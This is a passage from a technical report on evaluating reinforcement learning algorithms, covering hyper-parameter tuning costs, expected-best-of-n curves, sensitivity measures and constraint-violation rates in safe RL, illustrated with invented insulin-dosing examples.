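Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium made Lagrangian versions of PPO the standard baselines. Shared tasks make results easier to compare, but researchers still choose the hyper-parameter settings and often the cost limits. Stooke and colleagues, for example, used limits of 25, 50 and 200 on different tasks.

The papers also differ in which settings they report. Stooke and colleagues show the total excess across a wide range of learning rates, which is most useful to someone who has to guess the learning rate. Spoor and colleagues show results for all 25 fixed multipliers but only one setting for each automatic update, although users are more likely to need the automatic updates. Honari and colleagues tuned the multiplier and even the safety threshold of the competing algorithms for each task, so those algorithms appear at or near their best. None of the three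 papers drew settings at random from a stated distribution.

*CSPO* (2026) introduces a method for bringing an unsafe policy back within the limit faster and compares it with 11 others on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Most of the code comes from the public library OmniSafe, which makes the comparison easier to repeat. One of the paper's three research questions is how sensitive CSPO is to its safety parameters. A user choosing between CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian would need to know this for both methods.

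Averaging a constrained learner's cost over settings can hide violations, so the choice of what to average matters. Suppose an algorithm has a cost of 0 at half of its settings and 50 at the other half. Its average cost is 25, exactly at the limit, although half of its users would get twice the permitted cost. A low cost at one setting doesn't make up for a high cost at another, because each user runs only one setting. The violation rate, 50%, and the average excess over the limit, 12.5, both reveal the problem.

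### Convergence is not a safety test

Some Lagrangian methods have convergence guarantees. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which one such method converges to a locally optimal policy with probability 1. The learning rates must shrink over time, but not so quickly that learning stalls, and the multiplier's rate must become negligible compared with the policy's. Spoor and colleagues used a constant rate of 0.035 in their experiments, which doesn't meet these conditions. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves convergence for the last policy of the run by adding a regularisation term to the objective, and the weight on that term is another hyper-parameter.

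Convergence describes where training leads in the long run. It doesn't limit the cost along the way or guarantee that the policy is safe when a real run ends. A slow multiplier helps with the proof, but the agent does more harm before the penalty is high enough, as the minimum on total excess shows. In the table above, stopping the ordinary update at a random moment after it first met the limit would have left the policy above the limit between 21% and 47% of the time.

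Unlike high-confidence policy improvement, an ordinary Lagrangian method has no held-out test to catch an unsafe policy. A user could add one by testing the final policy on new episodes before deployment, much as HC-RLHF does for language models. But this would not reduce harm during training, and the user would need a trusted policy to fall back on if the new one fails the test.

### Tuning in a simulator first

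A practitioner with a good simulator can reasonably object that none of this matters much, because violations during training harm nobody, the search for a multiplier takes only computer time, and only the finished policy runs on the real system. Spoor and colleagues similarly suggest that, since Lagrangian methods approach the limit only gradually, it may be better to pick the best policy from training than to worry about violations along the way.

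Honari and colleagues provide some evidence that this can work. They trained a robot arm to pour coffee, both in a simulated copy of the arm and directly on the real one, and the two approaches performed comparably on the real arm. But the task is a mild test of safety, since a failure only spills coffee, and the simulator only had to model one well-understood machine.

Even with a perfect simulator, the chosen policy can exceed the cost limit. In the study by Spoor and colleagues, the best fixed multiplier is the one at which the average cost over ten seeds equals the limit. If individual runs are spread evenly around that average, about half of them exceed the limit. Choosing the best checkpoint from a noisy training run adds to the problem, because its measurements may have been good by chance. Practitioners can guard against both problems by training for a stricter limit, such as 20 instead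 of 25, and measuring the chosen policy's cost again on new simulated episodes.

An imperfect simulator is harder to guard against. If real patients react more strongly to insulin than simulated ones, a policy that just meets the limit in the simulator will exceed it in reality, however carefully the practitioner tuned the multiplier. Letting the agent keep learning on the real system could correct this, but then the multiplier and its learning rate matter again. If training in the simulator produced a multiplier of 3 and real patients need 4, then at a learning rate of 0.01 the multiplier would reach 4 only after real patients had incurred at least another 100 units of excess cost.

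## Counting the cost of tuning: results as a function of the number of tries

Skilled users with a good simulator rarely use a random setting, so an algorithm's average performance over settings may not match what any of them would get. An algorithm with a poor average may still be the best choice for everyone who tunes it.

Some questions also concern the best an algorithm can do. Patterson and colleagues accept tuned results for a new algorithm, because if it does badly even after extensive tuning, the problem may lie with the algorithm itself. They also accept them if someone could plausibly develop a way to set the new hyper-parameters automatically. One working setting is also enough to show that something is possible. For example, a researcher can show that a robot can learn to walk without exceeding a force limit by finding one setting at which it reliably does so, but has to search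 many of a rival algorithm's settings to show that the rival can't.

### Tuning on some seeds and testing on others

The case for reporting tuned results is stronger if tuning takes few tries. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) studied three widely used algorithms (PPO, DQN and SAC) on simple control problems, small grids and simulated walking robots. Almost every hyper-parameter mattered. The worst value was within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. But performance mostly changed gradually from one value to the next, which makes good values easier to find.

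They then compared three automatic tuning methods, each with a budget of ten full training runs: random search; DEHB, which starts many short runs and continues only the promising ones; and PB2, which trains several agents side by side and can change their settings during training. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, DEHB found settings for PPO that scored 71 or 72 (lower is better), compared with 81 for the best single run in a sweep of 125. PB2 was much less reliable and scored 305 when tuning all 11 hyper-parameters.

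On harder tasks, Eimer and colleagues allowed 16 or 64 runs. DEHB ranked slightly ahead of the published hand-tuned settings on three robot tasks and three video games, although the hand tuning for the games had used 810 runs. With only three tasks in each group, this is weak evidence that DEHB is better, but it suggests that good tuning in a simulator doesn't have to take many runs.

The same experiments show how misleading a tuned score can be. The table gives the score of the tuned settings on the seed used for tuning and on new seeds. Lower scores are better.

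| Tuning method | PPO on Acrobot, tuning seed | PPO on Acrobot, new seeds | SAC on Pendulum, tuning seed | SAC on Pendulum, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 71 | 341 | 112 | 151 |
| PB2 | 305 | 354 | 78 | 841 |
| Random search | 78 | 137 | 89 | 168 |

On Acrobot, DEHB's settings did almost five times worse on new seeds than on the seeds used for tuning. Tuning on three seeds instead of one improved random search's result on new seeds from 137 to 99 but worsened DEHB's from 341 to 381. Tuning on more seeds therefore doesn't reliably prevent this kind of overfitting, which testing on new seeds reveals.

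Eimer and colleagues therefore recommend a stricter form of tune-and-report. Researchers should keep the tuning and test seeds separate and report both, search over every hyper-parameter likely to matter, and state the search space, tuning method and budget. Every algorithm compared, including the older ones, should get the same search space and budget. In their definition, the quantity to minimise can be a failure indicator instead of the negative return, so a safety researcher could tune for the violation rate in the same way.

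Rerunning the chosen setting on fresh seeds removes the maximization bias from its score, but the result still tends to understate the algorithm's best because the sweep may have chosen the wrong setting. Suppose the best setting has a true score of 60, the runner-up has 50, and noise leads researchers to choose the runner-up in 30% of searches. Their fresh results would average 57. Patterson and colleagues warn that the maximum of a noisy function is hard to estimate and often takes a very large number of runs. According to *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013), no unbiased estimator exists for this problem in general.

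### The expected best of n tries

A tuned result also doesn't show how it depends on the number of tries. One compromise is to report the expected best result after n tries, for a range of values of n. Suppose a user draws n settings independently from the setting distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. The best score is at most v only if all n scores are at most v, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ, where V is the score of one random setting. Subtracting the probability that all n scores are below v leaves the probability that the best is exactly v. The expected best is therefore

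sum over all scores v of v × [ P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ ]

With N equally likely scores sorted from lowest to highest, the i-th score has weight (i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ. In an invented example, an algorithm has five equally likely settings with scores of 10, 20, 40, 50 and 80.

| Score | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 4% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 20% | 12% | 1.0% |
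| 40 | 20% | 20% | 6.8% |
| 50 | 20% | 28% | 25.0% |
| 80 | 20% | 36% | 67.2% |
| **Expected best** | **40.0** | **53.6** | **69.2** |

With one try, the result is the average over settings. With 20 tries it is 79.7, and it approaches the best case of 80 as the number of tries grows. Five tries aren't enough to guarantee finding the best setting, because the same setting can come up more than once. The average over settings and the best case are the two ends of one curve, and readers can look up the result for the number of tries they can run.

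*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) derived the expected best score of n runs. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting hyper-parameter searches in language processing by plotting this expected best score against the number of settings tried. A researcher who has tried 50 random settings can draw the curve from the existing scores, without any more runs. In one of their examples, two models sorted short texts into five classes by how positive they were. Logistic regression, a simple model, had the higher expected accuracy with up to about ten tries, and a neural network was better with more. Reporting only the best of 50 tries would have favored the neural network and hidden the advantage of logistic regression in small searches.

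The formula is biased when the researcher's settings are only a sample from a wide range. If the five scores above came from such a sample, two new draws would almost never be the same setting. Averaging the better score over the ten possible pairs of different settings gives 57.0 instead of 53.6. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the original formula is too low on average in this case and that the alternative is unbiased. In a simulation with 25 scores per model, the original formula gave the wrong winner for n between 20 and 25. The paper also found that, even with 50 scores, bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time at n = 20, so the right-hand part of the curve may be unreliable. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands that are valid for the whole curve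 with a limited number of scores, and favours plotting the median best result instead of the mean.

Noise in the scores causes an error in the opposite direction. Suppose every setting has a true score of 50, but each measured score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The formula gives an expected best of about 65 after ten tries, even though tuning improves nothing. Each score should therefore be computed from enough episodes to make this error small.

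### When every try uses the real system

Offline reinforcement learning algorithms, such as high-confidence policy improvement and SPIBB, learn a policy from recorded data. Training a hundred policies on the same records harms nobody, but finding the best one usually means running some of them on the real system.

In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) define the online evaluation budget as the number of policies that the user can run. They apply Dodge and colleagues' formula to this budget, counting each policy as one try. The table shows the expected best return on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

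| Algorithm | 1 policy | 2 policies | 3 policies | 4 policies | 8 policies | 30 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – | – |
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,477 | 1,545 | 1,636 | – |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1,148 | 1,318 | 1,439 | 1,691 | – |

Behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, comes first for budgets of up to three policies. CQL, which lowers its value estimates for actions that the data don't support, does better with eight or more. CRR is ahead of BREMEN with four policies but behind with eight. A comparison of final results would have put CQL far ahead of behavioural cloning, but CQL was tried with 30 settings and behavioural cloning with three.

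Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found similar reversals on other robot tasks. In new experiments on energy management, stock trading and an industrial control problem, this time with the same number of settings for each algorithm, behavioural cloning was again competitive when the budget was small. This is useful for safety, since a policy that imitates a trusted one well should stay close to it. They also tested ways of using the recorded data to choose which policies to run. With small budgets, choosing at random could be as good as these methods. Choosing the policies whose actions were closest to the recorded ones often worked reasonably well.

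Their budget counts policies and assumes that the user can measure each one accurately. With patients, an accurate measurement could take months. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, therefore count individual episodes:

1. They draw random settings from a fixed range for each algorithm and train 20 policies.
2. They run every policy for many episodes and store the returns.
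3. They choose eight of the policies at random and simulate a user who tries them one episode at a time. A bandit algorithm picks which policy to run next, balancing policies that look good against those it has rarely tried.
4. After each episode, they record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best.
5. They repeat the simulated search 500 times.

Their definition of a method includes the fixed range, which stays the same for every dataset, much as Jordan and colleagues treat a distribution over settings as part of a complete algorithm. In a comparison of ten algorithms on nine datasets, none was consistently best. ReBRAC was best for at least one number of episodes on five datasets, and IQL on four.

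More episodes sometimes led to a worse choice. Jackson and colleagues traced this to "distractor policies", which have a lower average return than the best policies but a higher maximum. Suppose one policy earns 60 in every episode, while each of three others earns 90 half of the time and 10 the other half, for an average of 50. Picking one of the four at random gives an average return of 52.5. Running each once and keeping the best gives 51.3, because there is an 87.5% chance that at least one of the erratic policies earns 90 and is chosen. If 10 stands for a day of dangerously low glucose, the user is also more likely to end up with a policy that causes such days.

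### Starting from settings that worked elsewhere

A new user needs fewer tries if settings that worked on other problems also work on the new one. The largest study of this question so far is *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* by Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026). They trained 162,864 policies with ten offline algorithms on 114 datasets, trying about 200 settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset.

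On tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 tries, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. Each policy's score was an average over 100 episodes, so even 25 tries would take 2,500 episodes, or almost seven years with one patient and one episode a day.

To find settings that transfer, Omi and colleagues took the best tenth of the tries on each task in a group and set each hyper-parameter to its median value among those tries. They then applied this setting to tasks outside the group without further tuning. They tested six algorithms on a total of 25 held-out tasks, scaling returns so that 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 is the average return in the recorded data.

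| Setting | Interquartile mean of scores |
|---|---|
| Defaults from a public code library | 0.47 |
| Median of good settings from other tasks | 0.70 |
| Tuned on the task itself | 0.93 |

The transferred settings provide about half of the benefit of full tuning without any tries on the new task. They are a better choice than a random setting, and a researcher who has one could use it as the first point on the curve. But their score of 0.70 is still below the average return in the recorded data, and because it is an interquartile mean, it leaves out the worst results. If the data came from a doctor's prescriptions, the typical new policy would be worse than those prescriptions, so good transfer doesn't remove the need for a safety test.

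By one measure, users who rely on a library's defaults are often no better off than those who draw settings at random, which partly answers the objection that nobody uses random settings. For each hyper-parameter, Omi and colleagues identified a region containing most of the values used in the best quarter of the tries. Depending on the algorithm, the library's defaults fell in this region 33% to 63% of the time, and random values from the search range 52% to 63% of the time. The measure considers one hyper-parameter at a time, however, so a random combination could still be worse than the defaults.

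### The harm done by rejected tries

The curve of expected best results measures only the policy that the user keeps. A user who runs five policies on patients may keep an excellent one, but the four rejected policies also affected patients. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge that they don't investigate the risks of evaluation, and that their focus on the maximum limits the method's use where risk matters.

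Researchers could plot the cumulative number of violations against n, next to the expected best return. This plot is this report's own suggestion and does not come from Kurenkov and Kolesnikov or Jackson and colleagues. The version below uses the earlier scores of 10, 20, 40, 50 and 80 and assumes the safe policy's return is 45, so three of the five policies are unsafe.

| Tries | Expected best return | Chance that the best policy found is unsafe | Expected number of tries with an unsafe policy |
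|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 60% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 53.6 | 36% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 69.2 | 7.8% | 3.0 |
| 20 | 79.7 | 0.004% | 12.0 |

More tries make the chosen policy safer, but they also increase the total harm done during tuning. Going from 5 tries to 20 raises the expected return by about 10 points and exposes patients to an unsafe policy nine more times. The expected number of unsafe tries among n independent random tries is n times the average violation rate over settings, so each extra try adds that average to the total. The average therefore still matters to users who have to tune on the real system.

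In constrained reinforcement learning, the plot could show the total excess cost instead of the number of violations. If the average excess across all settings is 12 minutes of low glucose a day and each try lasts 14 days, five tries cause 14 hours of low glucose beyond the limit.

The harm won't grow linearly with the number of tries if earlier results determine which setting the user tries next. A tuning program that learns to avoid dangerous settings would cause less harm per try as it goes on. One that looks only for high returns could cause more, particularly on tasks like those of Spoor and colleagues, where higher returns came with higher costs. Researchers would then have to simulate the whole search many times and add up the violations in each simulation. They could do this with Jackson and colleagues' procedure, without training more policies, if they stored each episode's cost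 along with its return. A user could reduce the harm by running only policies that have passed a safety test on recorded data, though each test adds another chance of passing an unsafe policy.

Plotting the expected best return against the expected harm would allow a fairer comparison between algorithms. Call the algorithm in the table Bold, and suppose that another, Cautious, has five equally likely scores of 40, 50, 50, 55 and 60, so one in five of its policies is unsafe. After three tries each, Bold has the higher expected best return, 61.1 against 56.3, but it has run an unsafe policy 1.8 times on average, against 0.6 for Cautious. A hospital that accepts an expected 0.6 unsafe tries can run Bold once, for an expected return of 40, or Cautious three times, for an expected best return of 56.3. If it accepts 3.0, it can run Bold five times or Cautious 15 times, and Bold then has the higher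 expected best return, 69.2 against 59.8.

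## Measuring sensitivity directly: how much an algorithm gains from tuning

A curve of expected best results shows how much extra tries help on one task. Someone who uses the same algorithm for many tasks, such as dosing insulin for different groups of patients, also needs to know whether a single setting works for all of them. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) proposed a way to measure this in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*. The problem grows as algorithms become more complicated. Adkins and colleagues count 3 hyper-parameters in basic Q-learning, 16 in DQN, 24 in PPO, and 41 in DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment.

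They define an algorithm's sensitivity as

(average score with the best setting for each environment) − (average score of the best single setting for all environments)

A setting's score in an environment is its average return over all of learning, rescaled so that the 5th percentile of all results in that environment becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. Without rescaling, the simulated robot HalfCheetah, where good PPO settings get returns of about 2,300, would far outweigh another robot, Swimmer, where they get about 33.

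In this invented example, the two environments are simulated adults and simulated children, and the algorithm has three settings.

| Setting | Score, adults | Score, children | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Balanced | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Exploring | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Tuning separately for each group means using Fast for adults and Exploring for children, which gives an average of 0.95. The best single setting is Balanced, with an average of 0.70, so the sensitivity is 0.25.

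A second measure, effective hyper-parameter dimensionality, is the smallest number of hyper-parameters a user must tune per environment to keep at least 95% of the fully tuned score. The others stay at their values in the best single setting. Suppose Fast differs from Balanced only in having a higher learning rate, and Exploring differs from Balanced only in having a higher entropy weight. The fourth combination, with both values high, fails in both groups. The fully tuned score is 0.95, so the target is 95% of that, or about 0.90. Tuning only the learning rate gives Fast for adults and Balanced for children, an average of 0.80. Tuning only the entropy weight gives 0.85. Neither reaches the target, so the dimensionality is 2.

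Both measures ignore settings that nobody would pick after tuning. If the algorithm had 97 more settings that scored zero in both groups, its sensitivity would still be 0.25, but its average over settings would fall from 0.63 to 0.02. Adkins and colleagues ignore such settings deliberately. They describe the performance percentiles of Jordan and colleagues as very general, but object that randomly sampled settings don't reflect how practitioners tune. But those 97 settings are the main danger for a user who has to guess which setting to use.

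The best single setting is also tuned, because the researcher picks it after seeing results from every environment. A user who tuned only on adults would choose Fast and score 0.3 on children, while one who tuned only on children would choose Exploring and score 0.2 on adults. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) comes closer to this situation by also testing each task with the setting that did best on all the other tasks.

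### What normalisation did to PPO

Adkins and colleagues tested plain PPO and six variants that normalise some of the quantities PPO learns from. PPO updates its policy using advantages, which estimate how much better an action was than the policy's usual behaviour. Larger rewards produce larger advantages and so larger updates. Rescaling the advantages should therefore let one setting work on more tasks, and many researchers believed it made PPO easier to tune.

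Adkins and colleagues varied four hyper-parameters: the learning rates of the policy and of the value estimates, the entropy weight, and a parameter that blends short-range and long-range estimates of return. Each took five values, giving 625 settings. They ran every setting of every version on five simulated robots with 200 seeds, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs.

The last column of the table follows from the definition. The best single setting's score is the tuned score minus the sensitivity, so it rises only if the tuned score rises by more than the sensitivity does.

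| Change to PPO | Tuned score | Sensitivity | Best single setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardise advantages within each batch | Higher | Higher, by less | Higher |
| Divide advantages by a percentile range (two versions) | Higher | Higher, by more | Lower |
| Compress value targets logarithmically | Lower | Perhaps slightly higher | Lower |
| Normalise observations (two versions) | About the same | Perhaps slightly lower | Unclear |

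All three ways of normalising advantages raised both tuned performance and sensitivity, and no version clearly improved on plain PPO in both respects. Dividing by the percentile range would look best on tuned scores alone, but a user who needs one setting for all five robots would do better with plain PPO. Higher tuned performance doesn't always come with higher sensitivity. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, one variant of the learning algorithm SAC reached a clearly higher peak than SAC at about the same sensitivity.

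The two percentile versions have similar trade-offs between tuned score and sensitivity, but the one that limits how far the division can enlarge small advantages reaches higher scores when the user tunes only a few hyper-parameters. If the user can tune only one, the best choice is the parameter that blends return estimates for plain PPO, and the learning rate of the value estimates for either percentile version.

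Dropping any one robot from the analysis left the versions in mostly the same positions relative to plain PPO. But the five tasks are similar, and Adkins and colleagues limit their conclusions to these tasks. They suggest that compressing value targets might have looked better on tasks whose rewards differed more in size.

A researcher could also lower an algorithm's sensitivity by adding easy tasks. If the insulin example had a third group in which every setting scored 1, the sensitivity would fall from 0.25 to 0.17. Normalising the scores partly counteracts this because it stretches small differences. Some tasks are much less demanding than others. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) found that performance varied strongly with the settings on HalfCheetah but stayed stable across most ranges on a simple pendulum.

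Maximization bias also inflates the measure, because tuning picks the highest-scoring setting separately in each environment. Suppose all 625 settings were equally good on all five robots, and single runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.2. The algorithm would still appear to have a sensitivity of about 0.15 with five seeds per setting, and about 0.02 with 200.

### Insensitive because uniformly bad

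An algorithm that fails at every setting gains nothing from tuning, so its sensitivity is zero. Steckelmacher, Plisnier and colleagues (2019), in *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Off-Policy Critics*, ran into a real case of this with a different measure. They introduced an algorithm called BDPI and compared its robustness with that of five others on LunarLander, a simulated landing task:

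1. They drew more than 2,000 random settings for each algorithm.
2. They ran each setting for 800 episodes and recorded the total reward.
3. They took four million random pairs of settings and computed the difference in reward for each pair.
4. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to pairs whose hyper-parameter values were close together.

A low result means that small changes in the setting make little difference to the reward.

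| Algorithm | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| DQN with prioritised replay | 930 |
| BDPI | 1,167 |
| DQN | 1,326 |
| A2C | 2,369 |
| PPO | 2,452 |
| ACKTR | 5,815 |

Steckelmacher and colleagues plotted the reward for every setting and saw that both versions of DQN did about equally badly everywhere, although DQN with prioritised replay looks the most robust. More than 35% of BDPI's settings beat the best setting of any other algorithm.

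The comparison between BDPI and the other algorithms is weaker evidence, because it comes from BDPI's own developers and covers one task. They also ran PPO, A2C and ACKTR with a single copy of the environment, to match BDPI, although users often run these algorithms with several copies to stabilise learning. The weights in step 4 are questionable too. The printed formula subtracts one setting's values directly from another's, so unless the researchers rescaled the values first, a difference of 5,000 in memory buffer size would far outweigh any difference in learning rate. None of this affects the warning about DQN, which is visible in the plot of raw rewards.

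An algorithm that always returns the doctor's prescription would appear perfectly insensitive to tuning in both return and violation rate. Adkins and colleagues avoid this kind of problem by plotting sensitivity against the tuned score.

### Whether good settings stay good

Neither measure shows which hyper-parameter values a user can safely reuse from a previous problem. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues studied this in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024), using two descendants of DQN, DER and DrQ(ε), on 26 Atari games. They varied 12 hyper-parameters, one at a time, in short training runs and in runs 100 times longer. With five seeds per setting, this took about 108,000 runs.

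Their consistency score starts by ranking the values of one hyper-parameter under each condition, such as each game. For each value, it takes the gap between its best and worst rank and divides by the largest possible gap. The score is the average over all the values. It is 0 if the ranking never changes, and a high score means that the user will probably have to tune the hyper-parameter again. In one of their examples, three values have these ranks in five games:

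| Value | Ranks in five games | Gap | Gap ÷ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Second | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 1.0 |

The score is 2.5 / 3, or 0.83, although the first value is the best in three of the games. One game in which it comes last is enough to produce the maximum gap. This emphasis may be right for a safety-minded user, whose own problem could resemble that game.

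Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that the best values mostly carry over between the two agents, but mostly not between short and long training, and not between games. The scores alone don't fully support this. All scores between the two agents were below 0.5, but two unrelated rankings of five values would score 0.4 on average. Unrelated rankings across 26 games would score almost 1, because nearly every value would come first in some game and last in another. Scores would therefore tend to be highest across games even if the rankings were no less consistent there.

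Individual results are more convincing. In long runs with DrQ(ε), a batch size of 4 was the best choice in four games and the worst in nearly all the others. A discount factor of 0.99 was the best for DER in 12 games and the worst in Private Eye. In Gopher, changing one of DER's hyper-parameters from its standard value multiplied the return by about 28. Updating the network after every step was best in short runs, but updating it every six steps was much better in long ones, so a user who chooses a setting in a short pilot could choose the wrong one for long-term use.

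*Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) tuned PPO to park a simulated car in a perpendicular space. The same hyper-parameter setting also worked for diagonal spaces but failed at parallel parking, which needed different learning rates, larger batches and longer training.

The hyper-parameter that matters most can differ from task to task. Omi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each hyper-parameter and performance for offline algorithms. For ACT, an algorithm that imitates recorded behaviour, the learning rate mattered most overall, but on five tasks the number of actions planned at once dominated. On 54 Atari games, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. Rank correlation can miss a hyper-parameter whose best value is in the middle of its range, because performance rises and then falls. Omi and colleagues also express each correlation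 as a share of the total for the task, so their figures can't show whether an algorithm is sensitive overall.

### Castro's objection to aggregate scores

Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, argues that researchers should rely less on aggregate scores and analyse each game separately. As evidence, Castro compares DQN with a later algorithm, Rainbow, on several subsets of Atari games and shows that their ranking can change dramatically with the subset. Researchers often use a subset to save computing time, and the choice varies between papers.

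This is a strong objection to averaging over environments. A doctor who treats children can look up the results for children, and an average that includes adults only obscures them. The objection is weaker against averaging over settings, because users who can't tune don't know in advance which setting will be good for them. Castro also wants methods that are robust to their hyper-parameters, and suggests checking whether each game's results depend on the hyper-parameters. Reporting an average over settings separately for each game is compatible with this advice.

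Averaging over settings can still hide information a user could act on. Each of these three invented algorithms has an average violation rate of 8%.

| Algorithm | Adults, setting 1 | Adults, setting 2 | Children, setting 1 | Children, setting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Y | 2% | 14% | 2% | 14% |
| Z | 2% | 14% | 14% | 2% |

X is dangerous for children at either setting. Averaging over settings shows this (2% for adults and 14% for children), but averaging over groups hides it. With Y, everyone should use setting 1, but only the average over groups shows this. With Z, every average is 8%, and only the full table shows that adults need setting 1 and children need setting 2. Z is also the only one of the three that benefits from tuning for each group, so a measure like that of Adkins and colleagues would flag only Z.

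The objection therefore applies to both kinds of average if a paper reports nothing else, but it applies more to averages over environments. Chandak and colleagues handled this well, averaging over settings but reporting each environment and speed of change separately. Averaging over environments can make sense when the weights represent something real. For example, a health authority that treats three adults for every child could use those proportions to estimate how many patients are harmed in total.

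### Sensitivity of the violation rate

Adkins and colleagues measure only return, but their formula can be adapted to safety by reversing the subtraction, since a lower violation rate is better. Sensitivity is then the lowest average violation rate that a single setting achieves across environments, minus the average of each environment's lowest rate.

An algorithm can be robust by one of these measures and fragile by the other. With a valid held-out safety test, a bad search setting can destroy the improvement but can't push the violation rate above α. When a hyper-parameter controls the weight on cost, the return can stay fairly stable while the violation rate changes substantially. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* tested fixed multipliers on several tasks and looked for the largest multiplier up to which the return stayed above 75% of its unpenalized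 value. It was 1 in a small navigation task called DarkRoom, 10 in two robot tasks and 30 in two others. In the last two, the return changed fairly modestly between multipliers of 0.3 and 30. The paper's selection rule uses the violation rate to choose among values with similar returns.

However, calculating the two sensitivities separately isn't enough. Here are invented violation rates for the three settings in the first example, with α = 5%.

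| Setting | Mean score | Violation rate, adults | Violation rate, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.60 | 4% | 3% |
| Balanced | 0.70 | 3% | 12% |
| Exploring | 0.60 | 2% | 4% |

Exploring has the lowest average violation rate, 3%, and choosing the safest setting for each group gives 2.5%, so the sensitivity of the violation rate is only half a percentage point. Yet a user who picks the best single setting for return gets Balanced, which violates the limit for children. The violation sensitivity is also zero for any algorithm with a setting at which it never changes the safe policy, however dangerous its other settings are.

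A more useful calculation would consider only settings that meet the limit in every environment where the user would apply them. Tuning for each group still gives 0.95, because Fast is safe for adults and Exploring is safe for children. A single setting must be safe for both groups, so the best score it can reach falls to 0.60 and the sensitivity rises from 0.25 to 0.35.

One could also combine return and safety into a single score before calculating sensitivity. *SB-TRPO* reports a "safe reward", the average return with every episode that contains a violation counted as zero. This score could go directly into the formula of Adkins and colleagues if returns are positive. If they are negative, counting an unsafe episode as zero would raise its score.

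A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that applies such a measure to constraint violations, but it did find sweeps within papers that introduce a single method. In *SB-TRPO*, changing the new hyper-parameter trades reward for cost along a roughly straight line. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to anticipate danger, reports robust performance when one learning rate varies between 0.005 and 0.02, but this result comes from one racing task and a single seed. Spoor and colleagues' experiments with 25 fixed multipliers on four tasks come closest to what the measure requires, although they vary only one hyper-parameter.

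*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) has a more extensive sweep, with 500 seeds, but the sweep varies the permitted probability of a violation, which is a user requirement rather than a hyper-parameter. The measured violation rates settled at between a quarter and half of the permitted rates. This shows that the algorithm is cautious on that task, but it doesn't show how sensitive the algorithm is to its hyper-parameters.

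Researchers who already run large sweeps could calculate the safety measures without more training, as long as they recorded violations and kept the failed runs. Adkins and colleagues left out settings that diverged in more than 10% of runs, and for the remaining settings they averaged only the runs that didn't diverge. This is defensible for measuring how well a tuned algorithm can perform, but it could remove the runs that matter for safety.

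Even 200 seeds per setting is a small sample for this purpose. If all 625 settings had a true violation rate of 5%, there would be about a 77% chance that at least one had an observed rate of 1% or less, so researchers would need to run fresh trials at the settings they selected.
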